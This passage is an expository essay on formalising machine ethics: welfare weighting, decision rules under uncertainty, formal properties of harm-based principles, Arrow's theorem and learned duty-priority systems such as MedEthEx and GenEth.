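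A doctor who can send the patients home only needs to know whether w is above 5/3. To help find out, the doctor could ask patients to imagine an operation that either cures or kills, and to give the highest risk of death, p, that they would accept. Health economists call this question a standard gamble. At that risk the expected harm equals the expected benefit, so pw = 1 − p, which gives w = (1 − p)/p. A patient who would accept a risk of up to 37.5% has a w of 5/3, while one who would accept only 10% has a w of 9. Since patients will disagree, using a single w for the whole group can give some of them a treatment that they think does more harm than good.

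Similar problems arise whenever a program puts different harms on one scale. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which most people would reject. In the burning building example, Limarga and colleagues first combined injuries and structural damage in one score. Their maximising test then permitted both evacuating first and putting out the fire before evacuating anyone. Both plans can pass only if the damage prevented by putting out the fire first exactly balances the injuries caused. When they ranked safety above the building, only the plans that evacuate first and then put out the fire remained.

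### Adding up different people's welfare

A standard gamble measures each patient's preferences on that patient's own scale, so it can't show that a cure does more for one patient than for another. Suppose there is only one dose, and it goes to whoever would gain more. Ann would gain 3 on her scale and Ben would gain 2 on his, so Ann gets it. Doubling every number on Ben's scale wouldn't change any of his choices, but his gain would become 4 and he would get the dose instead. To compare or add their gains, someone has to decide how many points on Ben's scale equal one point on Ann's, which philosophers and economists call an interpersonal comparison of welfare.

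Giving every cure a weight of 1 implicitly compares benefits between people, because it counts curing a patient in constant pain the same as curing one with mild symptoms. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no scientific test could justify comparisons of this kind. The usual reply is that people make rough ones all the time, and nobody seriously doubts that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another. Rough comparisons are enough when the difference is large, but a maximising program also acts on small differences.

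Economic benefit-cost analysis tries to avoid the problem by using money. It measures a benefit by what people would pay for it and a loss by what they would accept as compensation. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they don't actually compensate them.

This test can give a different result from a sum of welfare. Suppose a scheduling program can move an airport's night flights from a rich district to a poor one, with ten households in each. Each rich household would pay up to €1,000 for quiet nights, and each poor household would accept €300 to put up with the noise. An extra euro adds 1 unit of welfare to a rich household and 5 units to a poor one, which needs the money more.

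| | Ten rich households | Ten poor households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | +€10,000 | −€3,000 | +€7,000 |
| Welfare | +10,000 | −15,000 | −5,000 |

The move passes the economic test because each rich household could pay the poor households €300 and still be €700 ahead. But none of them actually pays, so total welfare falls. If they did pay, the poor households would be no worse off and total welfare would rise by 7,000.

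Defenders of the economic test reply that gains and losses even out over many projects, or that taxes can compensate the losers. This defence is reasonable where it is true, but people with little money tend to lose repeatedly under a rule that measures losses in money. Economists can correct for this by multiplying each household's gain or loss by the value of an extra euro to that household. The result is again a sum of welfare, which requires comparing welfare between people, and using money was supposed to avoid that comparison.

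### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

The version of Hal's dilemma in the 2025 paper by Kolker and colleagues has probabilities. Hal's next delivery of insulin is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin now, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. Each death counts as −10. The rules disagree about this lottery:

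| Rule | Steal | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost, measured against waiting | permissible | permissible |
| Highest expected value | permissible | impermissible |
| Least bad worst case | impermissible | permissible |
| Horty's dominance | permissible | permissible |
| Hypothetical retrospection, deaths only | permissible | impermissible |
| Hypothetical retrospection, deaths and a ban on theft | impermissible | permissible |

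The expected value of stealing is 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. Waiting is worse, at 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Stealing is therefore 3.4 better than waiting, which is enough to pass the benefit-cost rule. Waiting also passes, because it equals its own baseline. Dominance permits both options because each might turn out better than the other.

The worst-case rule compares the worst outcome of stealing, in which both die (−20), with the worst outcome of waiting, in which Hal dies (−10). It ignores how likely these outcomes are, so it would forbid the theft even if the chance of two deaths were one in a billion. A rule this cautious makes most sense when nobody has any idea of the probabilities.

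Prohibitions must also account for risk. Stealing has a 25% chance of causing Carla's death. A ban on any chance of killing would forbid the theft, but it would also forbid driving to work. A ban that applies only above some probability is more practical, and it forbids the theft if the limit is 20% but not if it is 30%. Setting a higher limit when the benefits are larger soon turns the ban into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, as Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*.

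**Hypothetical retrospection** is a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which the 2023 paper turns into a program. The agent imagines each possible outcome of each action and asks whether, looking back, it could still defend its choice given what it knew at the time. In Hansson's example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice because the chance was a good one, but a person who takes the apple can't defend giving up that chance.

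In the program, an outcome of one action counts as an objection to an outcome of another if it is better and its action also had the higher expected value. Each action's acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes that face no objection, and the program chooses the action with the highest acceptability. If Hal waits and dies, the objection is that he could have stolen the insulin and both might have lived, and stealing also had the higher expected value. This objection applies to 84% of the outcomes of waiting. If Hal steals and both die, waiting would have turned out better, but it had the lower expected value, so the objection fails and stealing is fully acceptable.

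With a single numerical scale, this procedure always gives the same result as maximising expected value. No objection can succeed against the action with the highest expected value, because every alternative has a lower one. An action with a lower expected value always faces at least one objection, because its worst outcome must be worse than the best outcome of the better action.

The procedure gives new answers only when it applies several principles. Suppose that Hal also accepts a ban on theft. Every outcome of stealing is now open to the objection that waiting would have avoided a theft, so stealing has an acceptability of 0. Waiting has an acceptability of 16%, so the program recommends it, which is strange because Hal will probably die if he waits. The program considers how probable an objection is but not how serious, so a theft that is certain to happen outweighs a death that is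 only probable. A breach of etiquette that was certain to happen would also outweigh the death, unless someone ranked the principles.

Kolker and colleagues' "utility classes" rank outcomes instead of principles. An outcome in a higher class outweighs any number of outcomes in a lower one. If a holiday is in a higher class than apples, for example, no number of apples is worth as much as the holiday. Because the program compares expected values in the highest class first, it would even give up a thousand apples for a one-in-a-million chance of the holiday.

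### Where the probabilities come from

Hansson (2004) writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people very rarely know exact probabilities outside textbook cases such as fair dice. A decision-maker who uses exact figures has chosen to simplify the problem.

The simplification can determine the verdict. In the 2023 paper's main example, a university library system can recommend a useful book to a student by drawing on other students' borrowing records. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing a test from 30% to 54%, but carries a 5% risk that the other students find out. If a pass is worth 1 and discovery −5, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.30 for staying silent. If the risk of discovery were 4%, the expected value would be 0.34, and the system should recommend the book. Probably no one could estimate that risk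 to within one percentage point.

Words are a more honest way to express such estimates, and the program accepts them. It uses a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, on which "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. But the verdict changes at 4.8%, within that range, so the phrase is too imprecise to determine what the library should do.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, instead use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. A risk might be "high" to degree 0.7, which means that it fits the description fairly well, not that harm has a 70% chance of happening. Human experts write the rules that turn these grades into decisions. They don't have to invent precise probabilities, but they still have to decide where "high" begins. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive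 Systems* (2026) lists the choice between probabilistic, fuzzy and other representations as an open question, and adds that people's ethical preferences are uncertain too. The weights, like the probabilities, may therefore need to be given as ranges.

### Finding out more before acting

An agent can sometimes reduce its uncertainty before it acts. *Epistemic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus* (Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2021) applies the situation calculus with knowledge to a car that can't stop in time for a pedestrian ahead but could swerve into a side road. Two people are crossing the side road, and the car doesn't know this but has an action that senses whether anyone is there. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to two people being there, going straight and swerving both kill one person on average. Sensing first lets it swerve only when the side road is clear,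 which halves the expected deaths.

Hal could do something similar by phoning Carla. Suppose the call takes no time and reveals whether she would die without her insulin. There is a 25% chance that she would. If she would die, Hal waits, with an expected value of −8.4. If she wouldn't, he takes the insulin, and his own remaining risk of death is 0.15/0.75 = 20%, for an expected value of −2. The whole plan has an expected value of 0.25 × (−8.4) + 0.75 × (−2) = −3.6, compared with −5 for stealing straight away.

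An expected-value rule therefore requires the call. The worst-case rule only permits it, because Hal may die whether he phones or waits, and the worst outcome of each plan has a value of −10.

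## Which formal properties tell one principle from another?

Changing a weight or adding an option can reverse a verdict, so two principles may agree on many cases and disagree on the next one. Limarga and colleagues instead compare principles by general properties, such as whether two plans that end in the same state always get the same verdict. They write five principles as selection functions, which return the permissible plans from a set of available plans, and determine which of fifteen properties each principle has.

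Two of the principles use a score for a plan's final state. Act utilitarianism permits the plans with the highest score, and the strict-improvement rule that Limarga and colleagues call Hedonism permits every plan whose final state scores higher than its starting state. The other three need no scores. Instead, the programmer lists which statements describe harms, and the program checks which of them are true at the start and end of each plan.

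### Three principles about harm

A harm is *unavoidable* if it is true after every available plan, and no principle of this kind holds an unavoidable harm against a plan. They differ in which avoidable harms they count:

- *No New Harm* permits a plan if it ends with no avoidable harm that was absent at the start.
- *Remove Harm* permits a plan if it ends with no avoidable harm that was present at the start.
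- *Harm Avoidance* permits a plan if it ends with no avoidable harm at all.

Write H(π) for the set of harms that are true after plan π, H₀ for the harms that are true at the start, and U for the unavoidable harms. The conditions for permitting π are then:

- No New Harm: H(π) \ H₀ ⊆ U
- Remove Harm: H(π) ∩ H₀ ⊆ U
- Harm Avoidance: H(π) ⊆ U

Here \ means "leaving out the members of", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

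Limarga and colleagues apply the principles to the robot in the burning building, which can put out the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, in any order. Any delay in evacuating leads to injuries, and the damage to the building grows for as long as the fire burns. The permissible plans depend on what the programmer lists as a harm:

| Harms listed | No New Harm | Remove Harm | Harm Avoidance |
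|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | plans that start with evacuation | all plans | plans that start with evacuation |
| Fire damage | all plans | plans that start with putting out the fire | plans that start with putting out the fire |
| Both | plans that start with evacuation | plans that start with putting out the fire | none |

If injuries are the only harm, Remove Harm permits every plan, including those in which people get hurt, because nobody is hurt at the start and there is nothing to remove. If fire damage is the only harm, No New Harm permits every plan, because the damage is already there. Fire damage has to be a harm that is present from the start and that the robot can remove only by dealing with the fire first. It can't simply be "the building is on fire", because evacuating everyone and then putting out the fire would end that harm too, yet Remove Harm forbids that plan.

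With both harms on the list, a robot that follows No New Harm evacuates people first, one that follows Remove Harm fights the fire first, and Harm Avoidance permits nothing. Limarga and colleagues state that every plan permissible under Harm Avoidance is also permissible under the other two principles. The converse is true as well, so Harm Avoidance permits exactly the plans that both of the others permit:

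1. Every harm in H(π) was either present at the start or absent, so H(π) consists of H(π) ∩ H₀ and H(π) \ H₀ together.
2. The whole of H(π) is therefore contained in U if and only if both of these parts are.
3. Harm Avoidance requires the whole to be in U, Remove Harm requires this of H(π) ∩ H₀, and No New Harm requires it of H(π) \ H₀.

No plan can start both with evacuation and with putting out the fire, which is why the last cell of the table is empty.

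### The fifteen properties

Limarga and colleagues base eight of their properties on the ethics literature:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Consequential Equivalence | Plans that end in the same state get the same verdict. |
| Maximal Welfare | No available plan scores higher than a permissible one. |
| Aggregationism | A plan that scores at least as high as a permissible plan is permissible too. |
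| Independence | A plan that is permissible in one set of plans is permissible in every set that contains it. |
| Beneficence | Every permissible plan scores higher than the starting state. |
| Positive Responsibility | Plans that make the same new facts true get the same verdict. |
| Negative Responsibility | Plans that leave the same old facts true get the same verdict. |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan that ends with the same harms or only some of them. |

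The other seven come from the theory of choice, which studies how choices should change when the options change. Limarga and colleagues took them from Lindström's *A semantic approach to nonmonotonic reasoning* (2022), which models default reasoning with selection functions that pick out the most plausible states of the world rather than permissible plans. In the formulas below, f(A) is the set of permissible plans when A is the set of available ones, and ∅ is the empty set.

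| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency Preservation | if A ≠ ∅, then f(A) ≠ ∅ | If any plan is available, at least one is permissible. |
| Iteration | f(f(A)) = f(A) | Applying the principle again to the permissible plans changes nothing. |
| Cut | if f(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then f(A) ⊆ f(B) | Removing impermissible plans never makes a permissible plan impermissible. |
| Aizerman | if f(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then f(B) ⊆ f(A) | Removing impermissible plans never makes an impermissible plan permissible. |
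| Chernoff | if B ⊆ A, then f(A) ∩ B ⊆ f(B) | Removing any plans never makes a remaining permissible plan impermissible. |
| Sen | if f(A) ∩ f(B) ≠ ∅, then f(A ∩ B) ⊆ f(A) ∩ f(B) | If some plan is permissible in both A and B, every plan that is permissible in their overlap is permissible in both. |
| Arrow | if B ⊆ A and f(A) ∩ B ≠ ∅, then f(A) ∩ B = f(B) | If a permissible plan remains after removing others, no verdict on the remaining plans changes. |

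*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) gives an example of a choice that violates Arrow's property. A diner picks apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that chocolate mousse is also available, so adding a third dessert reverses the choice between the first two.

Limarga and colleagues report the following results, where a tick means that the principle has the property:

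| Property | Act utilitarianism | Strict improvement | Harm Avoidance | No New Harm | Remove Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow, Chernoff, Sen, Cut and Iteration (all five) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Consequential Equivalence | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Aizerman | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Aggregationism | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Consistency Preservation | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| Maximal Welfare | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
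| Beneficence | – | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Independence | – | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Harmlessness | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Positive Responsibility | – | – | – | ✓ | – |
| Negative Responsibility | – | – | – | – | ✓ |

The theorem that accompanies this table omits the six choice properties ticked for strict improvement, but the ticks are correct. Strict improvement compares each plan with a fixed threshold, so adding or removing other plans never affects whether that plan passes.

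Only two of the seven choice properties, Consistency Preservation and Aizerman, distinguish the principles. The principles agree on the other five, but this amounts to a single result because Arrow's property implies Chernoff's and Sen's, Chernoff's implies Cut, and Cut implies Iteration.

Harm Avoidance combines a principle that has one of the responsibility properties with a principle that has the other, yet it has neither, which Limarga and colleagues call somewhat counterintuitive. Positive Responsibility requires a plan's permissibility to depend only on the new facts in the final state, and Negative Responsibility requires it to depend only on the old facts that remain. Under Harm Avoidance, it depends on both. If two plans add the same new facts but only one removes an old harm, Harm Avoidance may permit that plan and forbid the other.

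### What the ticks identify

The number of properties a principle has doesn't measure how good it is. A principle that forbids every plan in every situation has fourteen of the fifteen properties, lacking only Consistency Preservation, while none of the five real principles has more than ten. Most of the properties require something only if some plan is permissible, so a principle that never permits anything can't violate them.

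Limarga and colleagues propose that a formalisation is good if it has all the distinguishing properties of the principle it is meant to capture. For utilitarianism, these are Consequential Equivalence, Maximal Welfare and Aggregationism. The principle that forbids everything has all three, so it would count as a good formalisation of utilitarianism under this proposal.

They acknowledge that they have no representation result, meaning a theorem that only one kind of principle has a given set of properties. For act utilitarianism such a theorem is easy to supply. Suppose that a principle has Maximal Welfare, Aggregationism and Consistency Preservation:

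1. By Consistency Preservation, at least one available plan is permissible.
2. By Maximal Welfare, that plan has the highest score, and so does any other permissible plan.
3. By Aggregationism, every plan that ties with it is permissible.

The permissible plans are therefore exactly the ones with the highest score. But this result takes the score as given, and the three properties don't require it to measure everyone's welfare. A robot that maximised its owner's comfort and ignored everyone else would have the same ten properties as act utilitarianism. The robot has Consequential Equivalence because its owner's comfort is part of the outcome, but it is not impartial. It is therefore a counterexample to Limarga and colleagues' argument that Consequential Equivalence implies impartiality because it makes the verdict depend on the outcome and not on who is affected. Aggregationism doesn't rule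 out this robot either, because its formula, despite the name, doesn't include adding up the welfare of different people.

The properties of strict improvement don't identify it uniquely either. A rule that required a plan to beat the starting state by more than ten points would satisfy the same properties in the table.

### When nothing is permissible

If there are finitely many plans, act utilitarianism always permits at least one, even if they all make matters worse, because at least one must have the highest score. If there are infinitely many, it may permit none. For example, if a robot could always make a building slightly safer with one more patrol, no number of patrols would be best.

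The other four principles can leave a robot with no permissible plan. Strict improvement does so whenever no plan improves on the starting state. The harm principles can do so even though they excuse unavoidable harms, because they check each harm separately. In the burning building, the robot can avoid either the injuries or the damage but not both, so neither harm counts as unavoidable. Limarga and colleagues accept this, saying that Consistency Preservation may be less compelling for ethics than for choice because in a moral dilemma every plan may violate the moral principle.

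Empty selections also explain why the harm principles lack the Aizerman property. The harm principles do have Arrow's property. Suppose a plan π is permissible in A and still available in the smaller set B. Any harm of the relevant kind that is unavoidable in B is true after π, and because π is permissible in A, any such harm that is true after π is also unavoidable in A. The same harms are therefore unavoidable in both sets, so the verdicts are the same.

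Suppose that f(A) is not empty and that f(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A. All the permissible plans in A remain in B, so Arrow's property gives f(B) = f(A), and the Aizerman property holds. The harm principles can therefore violate it only when f(A) is empty. Lindström proves more generally that any selection function with Arrow's property and Consistency Preservation also has the Aizerman property. Limarga and colleagues cite this lemma but don't use it to explain their result.

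Suppose a patient will die unless given drug A, which causes deafness, or drug B, which causes blindness, and the robot considers only plans that save the patient's life. Each harm is avoidable by choosing the other drug, so No New Harm permits neither. If the hospital runs out of drug B, deafness becomes unavoidable and No New Harm permits drug A. No New Harm therefore violates the Aizerman property, under which removing an impermissible plan cannot make another impermissible plan permissible.

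Limarga and colleagues explain this differently. They say the harm principles permit every plan that reduces harm, and that a larger set may contain harm-reducing plans missing from a smaller one. But the Aizerman property applies only when the smaller set contains every plan that was permissible in the larger one, so no permissible plan can be missing. In the example, the larger set has no permissible plans.

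Strict improvement can also permit no plans, but it has the Aizerman property. If no plan in a set improves on the starting state, no plan in any subset of it does either.

The failure has practical consequences for a program that checks plans in batches. Economists call a selection function *path independent* if applying it to each batch and then to the survivors gives the same result as applying it to all the plans at once:

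f(A ∪ B) = f(f(A) ∪ f(B))

Lindström shows that a selection function defined on all sets of options is path independent exactly when it has the Chernoff and Aizerman properties. Act utilitarianism is path independent, because the best plan overall is also the best in its own batch. The harm principles are not path independent. Suppose a third drug, C, causes both deafness and chronic pain. If the program considers all three drugs together, No New Harm permits none of them. If the program puts A and B in one batch and C in another, No New Harm rejects A and B but permits C, because C's harms are unavoidable when it is the only option. C is then the only drug left in the final check, so the program permits it, even though it causes all the harm that A does and chronic pain as well.

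### How the results depend on the encoding

Limarga and colleagues let any statement count as harmful, including a combination of facts. But their result that No New Harm has Positive Responsibility is true only if every harm is a single fact.

Suppose that a robot has to light a lamp in a cellar where gas is already leaking. The model contains two facts, "gas" and "spark", and the harmful statement is "gas and spark". The robot can light the lamp at once or close the valve first, which gets rid of the gas:

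| Plan | New facts | Old facts that remain | "Gas and spark" at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light the lamp | spark | gas | true |
| Close the valve, then light the lamp | spark | none | false |

The harm is avoidable, and it is absent at the start because there is no spark yet. No New Harm therefore forbids lighting the lamp at once but permits lighting it after closing the valve. The two plans add the same new fact but get different verdicts, which violates Positive Responsibility.

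This can't happen if every harm is a single fact, because each new harm is then one of the new facts, and plans with the same new facts have the same new harms. In the cellar example, a programmer could restore the property by adding a third fact, "explosion", that becomes true only when a spark meets gas. Lighting the lamp immediately would then add a fact that the safer plan doesn't. The verdicts would be the same as before, so the principle wasn't at fault. Positive Responsibility is a poor test when a new fact is harmful only in combination with an old one.

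Remove Harm can fail to satisfy Negative Responsibility in a similar way if a harm consists of alternatives. Suppose that rubbish blocks the front exit of a building and that the harmful statement is "the front or the back exit is blocked". A robot can take the rubbish away or move it to the back exit. Both plans clear the front exit, so no fact that held at the start remains true under either. But the harm remains if the rubbish is at the back, so Remove Harm forbids moving it there and permits taking it away.

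The programmer also decides which harms count as new. Limarga and colleagues motivate Remove Harm with the example of a drowning child, because someone who walks past has caused no harm but has failed to end one. That is right if the harm is coded as "the child is in danger", which is true at the start. If the harm is coded as "the child is dead", it is false at the start and true at the end, so No New Harm forbids walking past as well. Their formula for No New Harm does not take into account who or what caused the harm. In the burning building, the fire hurts the employees, yet No New Harm still forbids the robot to deal with the fire first. The principle as coded is therefore broader than the idea behind it, that an agent should not be directly responsible for harm.

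Consequential Equivalence, which Limarga and colleagues call the hallmark of consequentialism, depends on the encoding too. Suppose a robot can calm a patient with either a lie or the truth. A ban on lying rules out only the first plan. If the final state records only the patient's mood, both plans end in the same state, so the ban lacks Consequential Equivalence. If the programmer adds the fact "the robot has lied", the plans end in different states and the ban has the property. Anyone who uses Consequential Equivalence to test for consequentialism must first decide which facts may count as part of an outcome.

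### Which principles maximise a ranking?

Act utilitarianism is the only one of the five principles with all seven choice properties. A theorem proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1959 explains what this combination means. As Brandt and Harrenstein state it, a selection function that always permits at least one option has Arrow's property if and only if it picks the top-ranked options from some complete and transitive ranking. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of options, with ties allowed. It is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x also ranks at least as high as z.

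It is easy to see that picking from the top of a fixed ranking gives Arrow's property. The other direction requires building a ranking from the verdicts:

1. Let x rank at least as high as y if x is permissible when x and y are the only options. One of the two must be permissible, so the ranking is complete.
2. To show that it is transitive, suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. Something in {x, y, z} is permissible. If z is, then the verdicts in {y, z} match those in the larger set, so y is permissible there too. If y is, then x is permissible there by the same reasoning. Hence x is permissible in {x, y, z} whatever else is, and so it is permissible in {x, z}.
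3. If x is permissible in a set A, it is permissible in every pair {x, y} from A, so nothing in A ranks above it.
4. If nothing in A ranks above x, take any permissible option y in A. The verdicts in {x, y} match those in A, and x is permissible in the pair, so x is permissible in A.

The theorem does not limit what the ranking measures. A robot that always chose the plan whose name came first alphabetically would have all seven choice properties. The choice properties therefore show that a principle maximises something, but only the ethical properties that involve a score connect the principle with welfare.

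The ranking can even represent duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a procedure that ranks the outcome of every act a theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. In its example, the view that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments, outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments rank above outcomes in which the agent breaks one. Maximising this ranking gives the same verdicts as the original view, but lying is now wrong because its outcome ranks lower rather than because God wills us not to lie.

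Some philosophers have concluded that every moral theory is a form of consequentialism with the right ranking. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that this is false if consequentialism means maximising exactly one complete ranking of outcomes. A theory does this if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality:* the permissible outcomes in a set are the same whoever is choosing.
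- *No moral dilemmas:* at least one outcome in every set is permissible.
- *Dominance:* if x is permissible and y is not when both are available, then y is never permissible when x is available.

All five principles meet the dominance condition, which follows from Arrow's property. If x is permissible in A and y is not, then only x is permissible in {x, y}. So y can't be permissible in any other set that contains x, because it would then have to be permissible in {x, y} too. None of the five principles refers to who is acting, so of Brown's conditions, only the ban on dilemmas rules any of them out.

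**Rights and agent neutrality.** Many people think that we must not violate a right even to prevent more violations by others. Suppose that only you violate a right in one outcome, and only I do in another. If each of us must avoid violating rights, I have to choose the first outcome and you have to choose the second. No single ranking of the two outcomes can produce both verdicts.

A common reply is to give each person their own ranking. Brown objects that personal rankings no longer pick out one thing that everybody ought to maximise. If we combine them into a single ranking, it has to compare my position in one outcome with yours in another. Those comparisons never affect a verdict, so many rankings fit the theory equally well. This is a good objection to the claim that all moral theories aim at "the good". It matters less to a programmer, who only needs some ranking that gives each robot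 the right verdicts.

Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance permits any outcome that is good enough, meaning that it has at least 80% of the highest available total well-being. It resembles the rule that lets a nurse fall short of the best plan by a fixed amount.

| Available totals | Lowest permissible total | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 |

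In the top row, 100 is permissible and 80 is not. By dominance, 80 should then never be permissible when 100 is available, but 80 is permissible in the bottom row. Although this rule bases every verdict on a welfare score, it does not maximise any complete ranking.

A polite guest who won't take the biggest slice of cake violates Chernoff's property, because removing the large slice makes the medium one impermissible. Amartya Sen used such cases to argue against imposing consistency conditions on rational choice. Brandt and Harrenstein reply that the model may have left something out. If the options are "take the medium slice and leave the large one" and "take the medium slice and leave the small one", the guest has made two different choices, which aren't inconsistent. This reply is convincing here, but redescribing options must have limits. If we describe an option differently every time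 the alternatives change, no option ever appears in two sets, and no principle can violate any of the properties about adding and removing options. Dietrich and List instead keep the same options and let the context determine which of the options' properties matter.

**Moral dilemmas.** Brown thinks moral dilemmas are implausible, and so counts it in consequentialism's favour that it excludes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Dreier has a similar view and would reject a theory for producing dilemmas. Others think dilemmas are real. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights produces a dilemma when all of someone's options violate a right, because nothing that person can do is permissible.

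Harm Avoidance sometimes permits no plan because its ranking of plans is incomplete. One plan ranks at least as high as another if it causes the same harms or only some of them, and the principle permits a plan if it ranks at least as high as every other. A plan that causes only deafness can't be compared with one that causes only blindness, so the principle permits neither when both are available.

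Brown argues that when a ranking is incomplete, we should permit every option that no alternative beats. Suppose a guide promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes them to Salisbury Cathedral. If the visitor later decides that the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be compared, the guide has still kept the promise, since no sight was more impressive than the cathedral.

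Applied to harm, this gives a rule that forbids a plan only if another available plan avoids at least one of its harms and adds no new ones. In the burning building, the robot may start with evacuation or with putting out the fire, but not with calling the fire department, which leads to both harms. The rule permits drugs A and B, and forbids drug C when A is available. It always permits at least one plan from a finite list, and it has the Aizerman property, so checking plans in batches is safe.

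But the revised rule no longer has Arrow's property or Sen's. If drug A runs out, drug C becomes permissible, because the deafness and pain it causes can't be compared with the blindness that drug B causes. By Arrow's theorem, a rule that always permits at least one option can have Arrow's property only if it is based on a complete ranking of the options. Producing that ranking requires deciding whether going blind is worse than going deaf and living in pain.

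## What should a system do when its principles conflict?

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties and that none of them always takes priority. He listed seven: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Ross called them *prima facie* duties, meaning each one binds us unless a weightier duty applies. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought to go, but if they come across a road accident on the way, the duty to help is weightier. The promise still counts, so they owe the friend an explanation.

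Ross gave no procedure for working out which duty is weightier and thought people have to judge each case for themselves. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) object that this lets people justify whatever they already wanted to do by declaring the convenient duty the most important. They propose learning which duty is weightier from cases on which ethicists agree.

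### Learning which duty prevails

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleagues built several systems on this plan. W.D. uses Ross's theory of duties, MedEthEx gives advice on a medical dilemma, and GenEth works in any domain. All three use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces if-then rules from examples.

In MedEthEx's dilemma, a competent adult refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores each action on three duties, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). In one case, a patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer, and he refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain.

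| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | +2 | −2 |

MedEthEx prefers one action to another if the differences meet all the conditions in at least one row of this table:

| Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| any | any | at least 3 |
| at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
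| at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

"Try again" fits the row that starts with "at least 1". The differences for "accept" are −2, −2 and +2, which fit no row, so the health worker should try again. Another patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although the infection will probably kill him. The differences for accepting his refusal are −4, −4 and +3, which fit the top row, so the worker should accept it.

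MedEthEx learned these conditions from four cases, and they settle all 18 cases that the scoring allows. They mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause either some harm or a large loss of benefit.

Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duty satisfaction. But Anderson and colleagues write that simple weights cannot capture how the duties relate, and their own cases show why. Let h, g and a be the weights of avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, none of them negative:

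1. Accepting the religious refusal requires 3a > 4h + 4g, so a is more than 4/3 of h + g.
2. Challenging the cancer patient requires 2h + 2g > 2a, so a is less than h + g.

No weights meet both conditions, partly because accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than accepting a confused one. If accepting the autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, the weights h = 4, g = 2 and a = 3 would reproduce all 18 verdicts.

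*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extends the method to other domains. It starts by treating all actions as equally preferable. It then raises the minimum differences until the principle gives no incorrect verdicts, adding a new clause whenever this would lose a correct one. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to add a missing feature or a finer scale.

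One example is a car that can take control from its driver. It should not do so when the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, but it should when the driver weaves about on an empty road. From these two cases, GenEth learns to prefer an action if either:

- its lane-keeping score is at least 1 higher
- neither its lane-keeping score nor its score for the driver's autonomy is more than 1 lower.

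This principle does not define a transitive relation, although Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can do so and that a robot can use the relation to sort its actions. Suppose three actions differ only in lane-keeping, with scores of −1, 0 and +1. The principle ranks −1 above 0 and 0 above +1, because it does not count a loss of one point, but it does not rank −1 above +1. A program that started with the best action and switched whenever it found a preferable one could end up with the worst. More training cases might remove this fault, but the form of the clauses does not prevent it.

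### Strict priority orders

A designer can instead rank the principles in advance. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) describe ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft that ranks plans by the principles they violate. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) give a general version in the programming language C. They hope to use it in training AI models as well as in choosing actions.

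Each principle in their program is a yes-or-no test with a priority. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The numbers only give an order, so 100 is not "twice as important" as 50. To compare two actions, the program counts the violations at each level:

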